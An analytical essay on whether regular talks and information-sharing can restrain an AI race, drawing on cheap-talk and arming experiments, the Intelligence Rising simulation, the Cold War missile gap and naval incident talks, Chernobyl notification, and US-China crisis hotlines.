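Laboratory games are better suited to testing the effect of talking, because the experimenter can allow messages in some sessions and forbid them in others. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports such an experiment with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, who earned about $10 each. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each round, players chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid both players more, but only if both chose it. In the easiest version, the risky option was worth choosing if a player was more than two-thirds sure that the partner would choose it too, the same threshold as in the stag hunt above. In the hardest version, the player had to be more than seven-eighths sure.

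In some sessions, one player in each pair could first send a non-binding note saying which option they intended to choose. The table shows the share of pairs in which both players cooperated, which in the stag hunts means choosing the risky option.

| Game | No notes | One player sends a note |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, easiest | 21% | 84% |
| Stag hunt, middle | 13% | 88% |
| Stag hunt, hardest | 17% | 86% |
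| Prisoner's dilemma | Not tested | 2% |

Nearly all players used their notes to promise the risky option, and nearly all kept the promise. The economist Robert Aumann had argued that such notes should make no difference, because even a player who means to play safe earns more if the partner takes the risk, and so has a reason to promise the risky option. Without notes, joint cooperation fell to about one pair in ten over the session, whereas with notes it hardly changed.

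In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of the senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten did. Similar students filling in the same kind of note were honest in the other game. This is probably the most useful laboratory result for anyone planning a forum, because it suggests that payoffs matter far more than participants' general honesty.

Charness also ran a stag hunt in which the sender had to choose an option before writing the note, and the notes lost most of their effect. Diplomats who meet after their government has decided are in a similar position, so talks may do more good if they are held before the decision.

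Other experiments have found smaller effects. In a similar game by Clark and colleagues, described by Charness, both players could send messages. They promised to choose the risky option 81 per cent of the time but chose it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich compared messages with information about what a partner had done in the previous round. Messages worked better in games where players had reason to believe them, while information about past conduct worked better in the other games.

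In larger groups, one nervous player can reduce what everyone earns. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) put 252 people into groups of nine for eight rounds. In one of their games, each player chose a number from 1 to 7, and the lowest number in the group limited what everyone could earn. If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30. If one player chose 1, that player earned $0.70 and anyone who had chosen 7 earned $0.10. Loss of control over AI is somewhat similar, since the least careful developer may determine how safe everyone is.

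About 80 per cent of players chose 7 in the first round, whether or not they could send messages. In three of the four groups without messages, a single player who chose 1 set off a rapid fall in the numbers chosen. By the end, none of those four groups had a majority choosing 7, compared with six of the eight groups that exchanged messages before every round. In a more forgiving game, where the middle number counted instead of the lowest, seven of eight groups succeeded with messages and two of eight without.

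The benefit of talking grew with repetition, which is encouraging for regular meetings. But in the two groups that failed in the harder game despite talking, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number. In one of those groups, the messages became almost useless. The same could happen to statements made in a forum if members don't do what they say.

The experimenter told the students the payoffs, which gave them a large advantage over governments. They also couldn't lose a war or an election. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what governments would do, but the gap between the two kinds of game is so wide that it would be surprising if it vanished entirely outside the laboratory.

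### Arming and striking first

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, designed a game closer to the military side of a race. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" (the instructions used neutral words such as "token") for AU$1. A player could strike for AU$1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90 per cent of later earnings. If both players had the same number, both were ruined, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker was ruined.

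Nobody could make money by striking. Selfish players who trusted each other to be sensible would have bought no rockets and left each other alone. Most players armed anyway:

| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| Rockets visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 70% | AU$2.43 |
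| The same, but the players can also trade | 27% | AU$3.27 |

Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer, because an attacker could no longer be sure of winning, but it did not reduce average spending. With visible rockets, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and in nine of these the leader struck at once. As in some of the race models, seeing a rival's strength did not make the players more restrained.

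Small gaps were more dangerous than large ones. When one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came while the two were still half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, apparently because the player in front felt safe enough to wait. Spending in these games was low partly because many turned violent early, so low spending is not a sign of restraint.

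In a game where paired players could buy rockets and strike each other, trade cut strikes from 70 to 27 per cent but did not reduce arming. Trade let the pair split AU$7 in each round if they agreed on shares, so a player who struck would lose future income.

None of these versions tested the effect of messages, but Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) did in a separate experiment on preventive war, in which a declining power must accept a rising power's offer or fight before the balance shifts further. Both communication and repeated interaction made war less likely. These findings are relevant to the fear that a country losing the AI race might attack before its rival finishes, although the students in the experiment were bargaining over a prize they could divide.

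Players also respond to shared danger. *The Costs of Conflict* reports an experiment in which people chose how much to arm and then whether to cooperate. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when larger arsenals made a fight more destructive. This fits the earlier example in which evidence of danger favours restraint, although these players learned of the danger from the experimenters, not from a rival.

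Some kinds of talk make matters worse. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter let players defending a market threaten potential entrants at no cost. The threats deterred opponents in early rounds, but players who had made them became more eager to fight. Officials who use a meeting mainly to announce red lines could harden their own positions in the same way.

The main weakness of the arming games is that a strike was cheap, private and final. A student could ruin a stranger with a mouse click and lose only AU$1.50, but a president who bombs a data centre risks retaliation against cities. Real leaders would presumably strike far less often than the students did. The two groups may be more alike in how they arm, because buying one more rocket as insurance feels prudent to both.

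### Role-playing the race

Simulation exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments but produce more detailed stories. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two states, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, such as passing a law or proposing a treaty, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep both its policy actions and its research secret. A facilitator decides what happens and narrates it.

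Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies, think tanks and an insurance firm, but many were students or trainees. At least 39 of the 43 games included somebody who worked on AI or was training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI.

Races were common in the games. When research was public, companies almost always competed to advance as fast as they could, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. In most games, states raced through their companies by funding them or buying their services. A state that was about to lose often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

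Players negotiated, but often too late. As the most powerful AI came within reach, the two states tried to reach a deal under time pressure and usually failed. When they did sign a deal, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or war. Deception was normal throughout. For example, one company signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret.

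The best results came when players recognised the danger early, spent years of game time building trust, and then agreed on a treaty with strict verification. This is the most direct support for regular talks from any of these exercises, but it also suggests that talks without verification are not enough. The teams that built trust early may have had more cooperative players, who would have done well anyway. Even after a good treaty, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

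Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on the pooled recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They do not count how many games ended in a race or a treaty, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so words like "often" and "usually" are not based on counts. The three men had also discussed their experiences with each other for years, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

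The design also pushes players towards a race. The game is partly meant to teach people about catastrophic risks, and its rules let companies pull ahead unless governments act early. The race is therefore partly a result of the game's assumptions. The broken treaties are more informative, because the rules allowed players to cheat secretly but did not require it.

It is also doubtful that the players imitated governments well. The facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. About half of the games took place in Britain, where players must have found it even harder to think like the Chinese leadership. None of the listed venues was in China. Games in which serving American and Chinese officials played themselves would be much better evidence, though neither government would have much reason to publish what happened.

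## The Cold War record: the missile gap and the naval incident talks

In December 1957 American intelligence agencies warned that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union actually had four launchers. Americans called the imaginary Soviet lead the missile gap. It is a good test of whether better information ends a race, because the fear of falling behind was strong and mistaken, and the US government learned the truth while its own missile programme was still young. The second case is the yearly talks about dangerous encounters at sea that the American and Soviet navies began in the 1970s. It tests whether regular meetings change how rivals behave.

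### Where the 500 missiles came from

The alarm began when the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's 2013 CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. At an air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers over Moscow. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed and that production would speed up, and by 1956 the official forecast was 500 bombers within four or five years. That was also roughly the number the Soviet Union would need to destroy its likely targets, according to American studies.

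CIA economists then looked at the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. These ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, which meant the factory was making bombers in batches of five rather than ten. The bomber forecast collapsed around the time Sputnik was launched. In Kaplan's account, the Air Force analysts essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

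The forecasts for mid-1961 then came down in stages:

| Date of estimate | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 (for that month) | 10–25 | – |
| Actual number in mid-1961 | 4 | |

Analysts could follow Soviet test flights by radar, but they could not see most of the places where missiles might be deployed. CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) says that the intelligence agencies "grossly overestimated" the Soviet programme because they did not dare treat a lack of evidence for missile bases as evidence that there were none. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs.

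There were clues that he was bluffing. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts noticed that the Soviet Union had tested only 15 ICBMs since the previous November, not the 20 to 30 they had expected. They concluded that it was not running a crash programme. The CIA later decided that Soviet leaders had probably chosen in 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for something better. The SS-6 was enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. But it flew well, so its continued tests persuaded American analysts that many more were coming.

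### Who gained from the alarm

The Air Force forecast the most Soviet missiles and wanted several thousand of its own. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower figures. In August 1960 the CIA expected 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The actual number of launchers was 91. The Army and Navy had a motive to play down the threat and came closest, but their forecast was still more than twice the actual number.

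Companies and politicians had their own reasons to believe the high figures. Thomas Lanphier, a well-connected former officer, worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 he told Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, that the agency's staff were misleading Dulles about how many missiles the Soviet Union had tested. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had once run the Air Force, went with him. The CIA knew of six ICBM tests. A committee looked for more, found none, and suspected that Lanphier's sources had also counted shorter-range missiles. Symington kept warning about the gap, as did John Kennedy, who used it in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

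Experts outside government had trouble checking any of this. RAND, which then worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and saw mostly Air Force figures. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they assumed an attack by 150 missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barns and medieval monasteries.

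President Eisenhower was calmer, because he had asked an aide what became of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. He could not explain his doubts in public because some of his best evidence came from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. When Dulles told senators in January 1960 that the Soviet programme was orderly rather than frantic, they accused the administration of switching its estimates from what the Soviet Union could build to what it probably intended to build. The administration had made that switch, and it made the estimates more accurate.

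Americans feared a short period of danger as much as a permanent Soviet lead. In a declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the Office of the Historian, analysts asked whether Soviet leaders might gain enough of an advantage in 1961 to "impose their will". After that, the United States expected to have more missiles in protected sites. An error of a year or two in the forecast could therefore make an adequate American force seem helpless.

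### What the satellites showed

In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. It still took a year to settle the argument over the missile gap, because one photograph could confirm a missile base but ruling out others required full coverage. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called Khrushchev's missile force a hoax. By September, photographs had shown that many suspected sites were not missile bases or were still under construction, and the official estimate of Soviet launchers fell to between 10 and 25.

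Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, looked through satellite photographs himself in January 1961. In February he said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, according to Military Wiki. The new administration had come to office warning of a missile gap, but within weeks it had good reason to doubt there was one.

### Why the building went on

The United States nevertheless kept building until it had 1,054 ICBMs in 1967, and hundreds of missiles on submarines. One reason was momentum. After Sputnik the government had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for nuclear attack, and by 1961 these had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress. In David Halberstam's history of the Kennedy years, *The Best and the Brightest*, White House advisers argue that about 450 of the new Minuteman missiles would be enough. McNamara agrees but asks for 950, because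 he thinks Congress would not forgive a smaller request.

Satellite photographs also reveal little about what a rival will build next. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that the United States had armed itself against a large Soviet build-up that was possible but had not happened, and that it would have needed fewer weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. He was defending his own decision, but the explanation is plausible. Building a missile force takes years, so a government that waits for photographs of a rival's finished missiles may respond too late.

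Better information may still have kept the American force from growing even larger. A thousand Minutemen were far fewer than the Air Force wanted, and McNamara would have found it harder to refuse the rest if people had still believed the Soviets had hundreds of missiles. Bird and Bird write that the 1961 estimate gave the government its first sound basis in over seven years for planning what weapons to buy.

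The truth about the missile gap removed an American fear of falling behind, but it also drew attention to a Soviet weakness that Moscow then worked hard to repair. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and historians usually count the wish to make up for his shortage of ICBMs among his motives. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBMs built or under construction.

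None of this information came from talks. Khrushchev was lying about his missiles, and regular talks in 1959 would presumably have given him another opportunity to lie. His behavior fits Fearon's warning that governments exaggerate their strength.

The historian Niall Ferguson compares this period with the present and, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), argues for a rapid move to détente, a relaxation of tension between rivals, based on arms control for AI. The comparison is a little discouraging, because Washington and Moscow did not sign their first agreement to limit long-range missiles until 1972, eleven years after the missile gap disappeared, and by then each could destroy the other.

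### Collisions at sea

Satellites also made air clashes between the United States and the Soviet Union much rarer, without any agreement. Between 1945 and 1960, these clashes killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators, according to the naval historian David Winkler, quoted in the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018). Many of the American aircraft were on spying missions near or over Soviet territory, and satellites later took over some of that work.

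Encounters at sea became more dangerous as the Soviet navy grew and sailed further from home. Soviet ships followed American aircraft carriers, American ships and aircraft followed Soviet ships, and crews on both sides tried to intimidate each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two different Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the American carrier *Essex*, killing its whole crew. A captain who saw an aircraft coming straight at his ship had very little time to decide whether the pilot was showing off or attacking.

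The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three main reasons for the agreement that followed. Both governments worried that a collision could escalate into war, even nuclear war. Relations between them were improving. And the two navies now spied on each other in similar ways, so each had ships and aircraft that the other could harass.

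They think the fear of escalation probably mattered most. In 1970 the Soviet navy had held an exercise with more than 200 vessels in several seas, which showed how many ships a single accident could draw in. A Soviet interpreter said privately that his admirals also worried about their own young captains, some of whom lacked the skill or maturity to manoeuvre close to American ships far from home. The Soviet Union also had a growing merchant fleet to protect, and its navy may have enjoyed the prestige of dealing directly with the Americans.

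### The rules and the navy channel

The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from politics. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

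Its rules, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, deal mostly with specific bad habits:

- Ships must take steps to avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations.
- Ships that are spying must keep a safe distance from the ships they watch.
- Crews may not pretend to attack, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots may not practise attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
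- Ships must warn others when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Captains manoeuvring close together had to use recognised international signals, including flags, so that a sudden turn would not look like the start of an attack. The agreement set no minimum distance in metres. JIIA, a Japanese research institute, notes that it relied on captains' self-control.

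When an American crew thought a Soviet ship had broken the rules, the US Navy complained to the Soviet naval attaché, an officer at the embassy in Washington. The Soviet navy could complain to the American attaché in Moscow. Delegations from the two navies met once a year to go through their lists of incidents. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that also banned pretend attacks on civilian ships.

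The two governments had other channels. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled, they agreed to set up the Moscow-Washington hotline. It carried written messages between the two leaders by teleprinter, not telephone calls. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to help the *Liberty*, an American ship under attack, so that the Soviets would not think the aircraft were joining the war.

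In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. The staff exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests and information that arms treaties required. This gave officials regular practice at sending and receiving messages, whereas a hotline may sit idle for years before a crisis.

### The annual reviews in bad years

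In 1980 the head of the US Navy considered postponing the naval review due in Moscow on 12 May. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the Americans had accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser persuaded officials not to postpone the review. The adviser argued that the Soviet Union might call a postponement a breach and demand new terms, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*.

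The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but declined the more lavish entertainment. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they went to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. The talks themselves stayed cordial from 1981 through 1983, some of the tensest years of the Cold War.

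The talks also seem to have changed what crews did. John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, told reporters in 1983 that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its procedures after the Soviet delegation complained about how American pilots approached its bombers. This is better evidence than friendly speeches, because each navy asked for a specific change and could see whether it got one.

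### How much the agreement explains

In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he gave no figures, and historians have no consistent yearly count to check his claim against. Bogart, in *Incidents at Sea*, reviews a history by Winkler that lists some 250 hostile encounters, but the list covers notable cases rather than every close pass. Reported incidents could also rise even as captains behaved better, because a complaints procedure may lead crews to report things they would previously have ignored.

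The number of incidents had already fallen once without an agreement. Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop from late 1968 to the end of 1969, followed by a rise in 1970. They attribute the drop partly to American expressions of concern. Some of the later fall may also have come from better relations in the 1970s, or from Soviet captains gaining experience. But better relations can't explain why the improvement lasted into the 1980s, when relations were terrible. The agreement probably deserves a good part of the credit, and Redden and Saunders call it "invaluable" in reducing both the number and severity of confrontations.

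Admirers of the agreement usually credit the way the navies ran it. Officers on both sides knew what it was like to have a destroyer cut across their bow, and they could discuss ship handling without discussing Afghanistan. The meetings attracted little publicity, so neither delegation had to perform for voters or party leaders. Reviewing a short list of incidents also left less room for argument than a general debate about who was threatening whom.

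These habits worked because both navies had something to lose. A collision could kill sailors on either ship, and a navy that harassed the other's spy ships could expect the same treatment for its own. Cheating was also hard to hide, since several hundred people, some with cameras, would see a pilot dive at a cruiser. Neither side gave up much by following the rules, because neither needed near-collisions to win the Cold War. In Charness's laboratory games, promises worked when both players gained by keeping them and failed when cheating was more profitable. By that standard, safety at sea was an easy subject for an agreement. Redden and Saunders thought the conditions behind the Cold War agreement were too weak between the United States and China in 2012 to produce similar restraint near China's coast.

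### What the agreement left alone

Captains still did dangerous things when their governments wanted them to. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron*, which had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union to assert a right of passage. Both crews knew the rules, but their governments disagreed about whether the American ships were allowed to be there. The agreement also did little about submarines following each other under water. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and again in 1993, after the Cold War ended.

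The agreement also did not limit how many ships either country could build, what weapons they carried or where they sailed. Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian who spoke at the Wilson Center event announced in *Beyond Competition*, argues that the agreement did not ease tension and only changed the form of the confrontation. The first claim is hard to dispute, because while Lehman was praising the agreement in the 1980s, he was also trying to build a 600-ship navy and sending carriers to exercise closer to Soviet waters. He evidently saw no contradiction, since a navy that expects to spend years close to its rival has good reason to avoid accidental collisions.

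## Warnings that came late and hotlines that went unanswered

The Soviet and American navies met every year through some of the tensest years of the Cold War. But when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government warned nobody abroad. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention about such warnings. China and the United States have had an emergency telephone line since 1998, and their experience suggests that it is much easier for governments to promise to talk in a crisis than to do so.

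### How other countries learned of Chernobyl

On the morning of 28 April, a monitor at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station detected radioactivity on workers walking past it, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. Staff found more on the ground outside. Managers sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to the Kyiv Post. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection received reports of raised radiation at about 10 a.m., and its emergency group met half an hour later, according to the institute's *Chernobyl* (1986). High readings elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland, and the wind direction, pointed to a source in the east. Moscow confirmed the Chernobyl accident late that night, nearly three days after it happened.

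At first the Soviet leaders did not know how bad the Chernobyl accident was. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) describes the energy ministry's first report to the Politburo, in which the ministry claimed that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and that nobody needed to leave the nearby city of Pripyat. The plant's director had reported that the reactor was undamaged. Even if Soviet leaders had promptly and sincerely warned Sweden that morning, they might therefore have given it wrong information.

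By 27 April the leaders knew enough to order the evacuation of Pripyat. The next day Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, told the Politburo that the radioactive cloud had already reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania. RNA News' *Chernobyl Declassified Files Translated 4* reprints the minutes of that meeting. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to issue a statement quickly, and several others agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, for many years the ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion anyway. Andrei Gromyko, a former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic. He also suggested telling friendly countries more, because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first. Nobody in these minutes proposed warning the countries downwind.

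Gorbachev then said nothing in public for 18 days, as Time's *Soviet Union Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive* notes. The Los Angeles Times (1986) found that in the first two weeks the Soviet media seemed to put more effort into denouncing Western coverage than into reporting on the accident.

Fear of panic and habitual secrecy explain much of this silence, but Soviet officials also had reason to think that the United States would exploit bad news. Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs for President Reagan, called Moscow's handling of the accident a "PR fiasco" in a memo that the National Security Archive published. He thought the United States could benefit from it indirectly, but warned that exploiting it too openly might drive Gorbachev into a corner in later negotiations.

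Silence also made true statements hard to believe. When the Soviet Union announced that two people had died, American intelligence analysts called the figure "preposterous", although it was correct for the first day. The analysts had assumed that about 100 people were close to the reactor, and after days of evasion they had little reason to trust Moscow.

The Soviet leadership hid the cause of the Chernobyl accident for longer than it hid the accident itself. On 3 July the head of the official inquiry told the Politburo that reactors of this design were potentially dangerous (Savranskaya, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, 2020). Sixteen days later the Politburo publicly blamed gross negligence (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence*, 1986). Swedish farmers could keep their cows indoors without knowing why the reactor had exploded, but foreign governments needed to know the cause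 to judge whether it could happen again at another Soviet plant. After an AI incident, the cause is probably more useful to know than the fact that the incident happened, because another laboratory may be training a similar model.

The disaster seems to have strengthened Gorbachev's fear of nuclear technology. At a later Politburo session he insisted on informing the West, and said that one or two more such accidents would be worse than a total nuclear war. This somewhat supports the idea that evidence of a shared danger makes leaders more willing to accept restraint, but it doesn't prove it, because he had already proposed eliminating nuclear weapons in January, three months before the explosion.

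### The early-notification convention

In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, but the Soviet Union had not followed them. After Chernobyl the leaders of seven industrial countries asked for stronger arrangements. The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

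The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, transport, radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and power sources in spacecraft. It requires notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

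The state concerned must then "forthwith" tell the countries that are or may be physically affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and must tell the IAEA too. This first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The IAEA passes it on to other governments. The state must promptly follow it with whatever it knows about:

- the facility, and the known or suspected cause, as far as it affects the spread of radioactive material
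- the kind, amount and height of the release
- the weather, radiation measurements and how the release is likely to behave
- protective measures outside the site.

It must also send updates, and every party has to keep a contact point open at all hours.

These duties leave a government much freedom. It decides for itself whether a release could matter abroad, and the convention sets no deadline in hours and provides for no inspections or penalties. A government can send information in confidence, refuse in advance to accept arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and withdraw with a year's notice. Reporting other nuclear accidents is voluntary. The convention doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers promised to report those too. It doesn't require a government to accept blame, which probably helped the Soviet Union agree to it so soon.

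Governments have used this freedom. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan reported to the IAEA from the first day, but South Korea complained that it had no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea that April. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material not found in nature. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government claimed responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm health, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if the scientists were right.

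War can also make it unclear which government should report an accident. In February 2022 Ukraine told the IAEA that Russian troops had seized the Chernobyl site, and in March it reported a fire at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant during fighting there. The convention probably did not require either report, because neither event caused a release that threatened other countries, but Ukraine wanted the world to know. Russia then occupied Zaporizhzhia, and both governments now claim the plant. If an accident happened there, each might say that notification was its own job, or blame the other and dispute the facts.

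### Three channels between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 to prevent clashes at sea and in the air. It provided for meetings between officers but, unlike the Soviet-American naval agreement of 1972, contained no rules for captains and pilots. In 2014 the two militaries added rules that are not legally binding. A hotline between the two countries' leaders also opened in 1998, and a telephone link between their defence ministries followed in 2008.

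Officials must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call on the defence link, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They work on AI policy at IAPS, a research institute, and want a separate channel for AI, so they have some reason to stress the faults of existing ones.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had misidentified the building, but many people in China did not believe this. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered. President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin until 14 May, and China suspended military contacts.

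On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. By Karson and Koh's account, the hotline again went unanswered. Diplomats did talk, and after 11 days they agreed on a letter of regret that allowed the 24 Americans to go home. The two militaries did not use the maritime agreement to discuss the collision until September, at a special meeting in Guam.

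After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled maritime talks, annual defence policy talks and planned calls between senior commanders. Accounts differ on whether China also suspended the hotline. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that it did, while Karson and Koh write that the defence telephone link stayed formally open but was of no practical use because China had cancelled so much around it. Their account fits the Chinese foreign ministry's published list of countermeasures, which named meetings but not the telephone link.

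In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart straight afterwards. China openly refused, so a faster phone line would not have helped. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had used force against the balloon and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

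China has taken at least one important call. On 28 and 29 October 2020, American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a crisis communications working group by video (Defense-Aerospace, 2020). The South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* described unfounded rumours at the time that the Trump administration was planning to attack islands that China claims. On 30 October General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. The next year, Milley told the Senate that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about an attack.

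### Protest or safety measure

American officials usually say that both countries need military contact most when relations are bad. The Pentagon's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) records support for a wider range of contacts between the two militaries. China had cancelled the policy talks for two years before they resumed in January 2024. A senior American official then called them "routine annual talks, or at least that's how we view them", according to CNN's *US and Chinese officials met this week at the Pentagon to discuss* (2024).

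Beijing has often treated agreeing to meet as a favour that it can withdraw. Cancelling a meeting is an easy way to protest, and leaders can reverse it without embarrassment. Withholding meetings also gives China something to bargain with. In 2023, for example, China's defence minister was under American sanctions and would not meet Austin in Singapore while they remained in place. The United States has protested this way too, suspending military contacts with China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*).

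China's objection to rules for encounters is more serious. Most of the dangerous meetings happen near China's coast, where American ships and aircraft patrol and collect information. If both sides follow good rules, these patrols become safer for the Americans, and Washington can send more of them. From China's point of view, the surest way to prevent a collision is for the Americans to stay away. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) quotes a Chinese military statement, issued after maritime talks in Hawaii in May 2026, that praised communication between the two forces but condemned close-in reconnaissance and activity "under the pretext of freedom of navigation".

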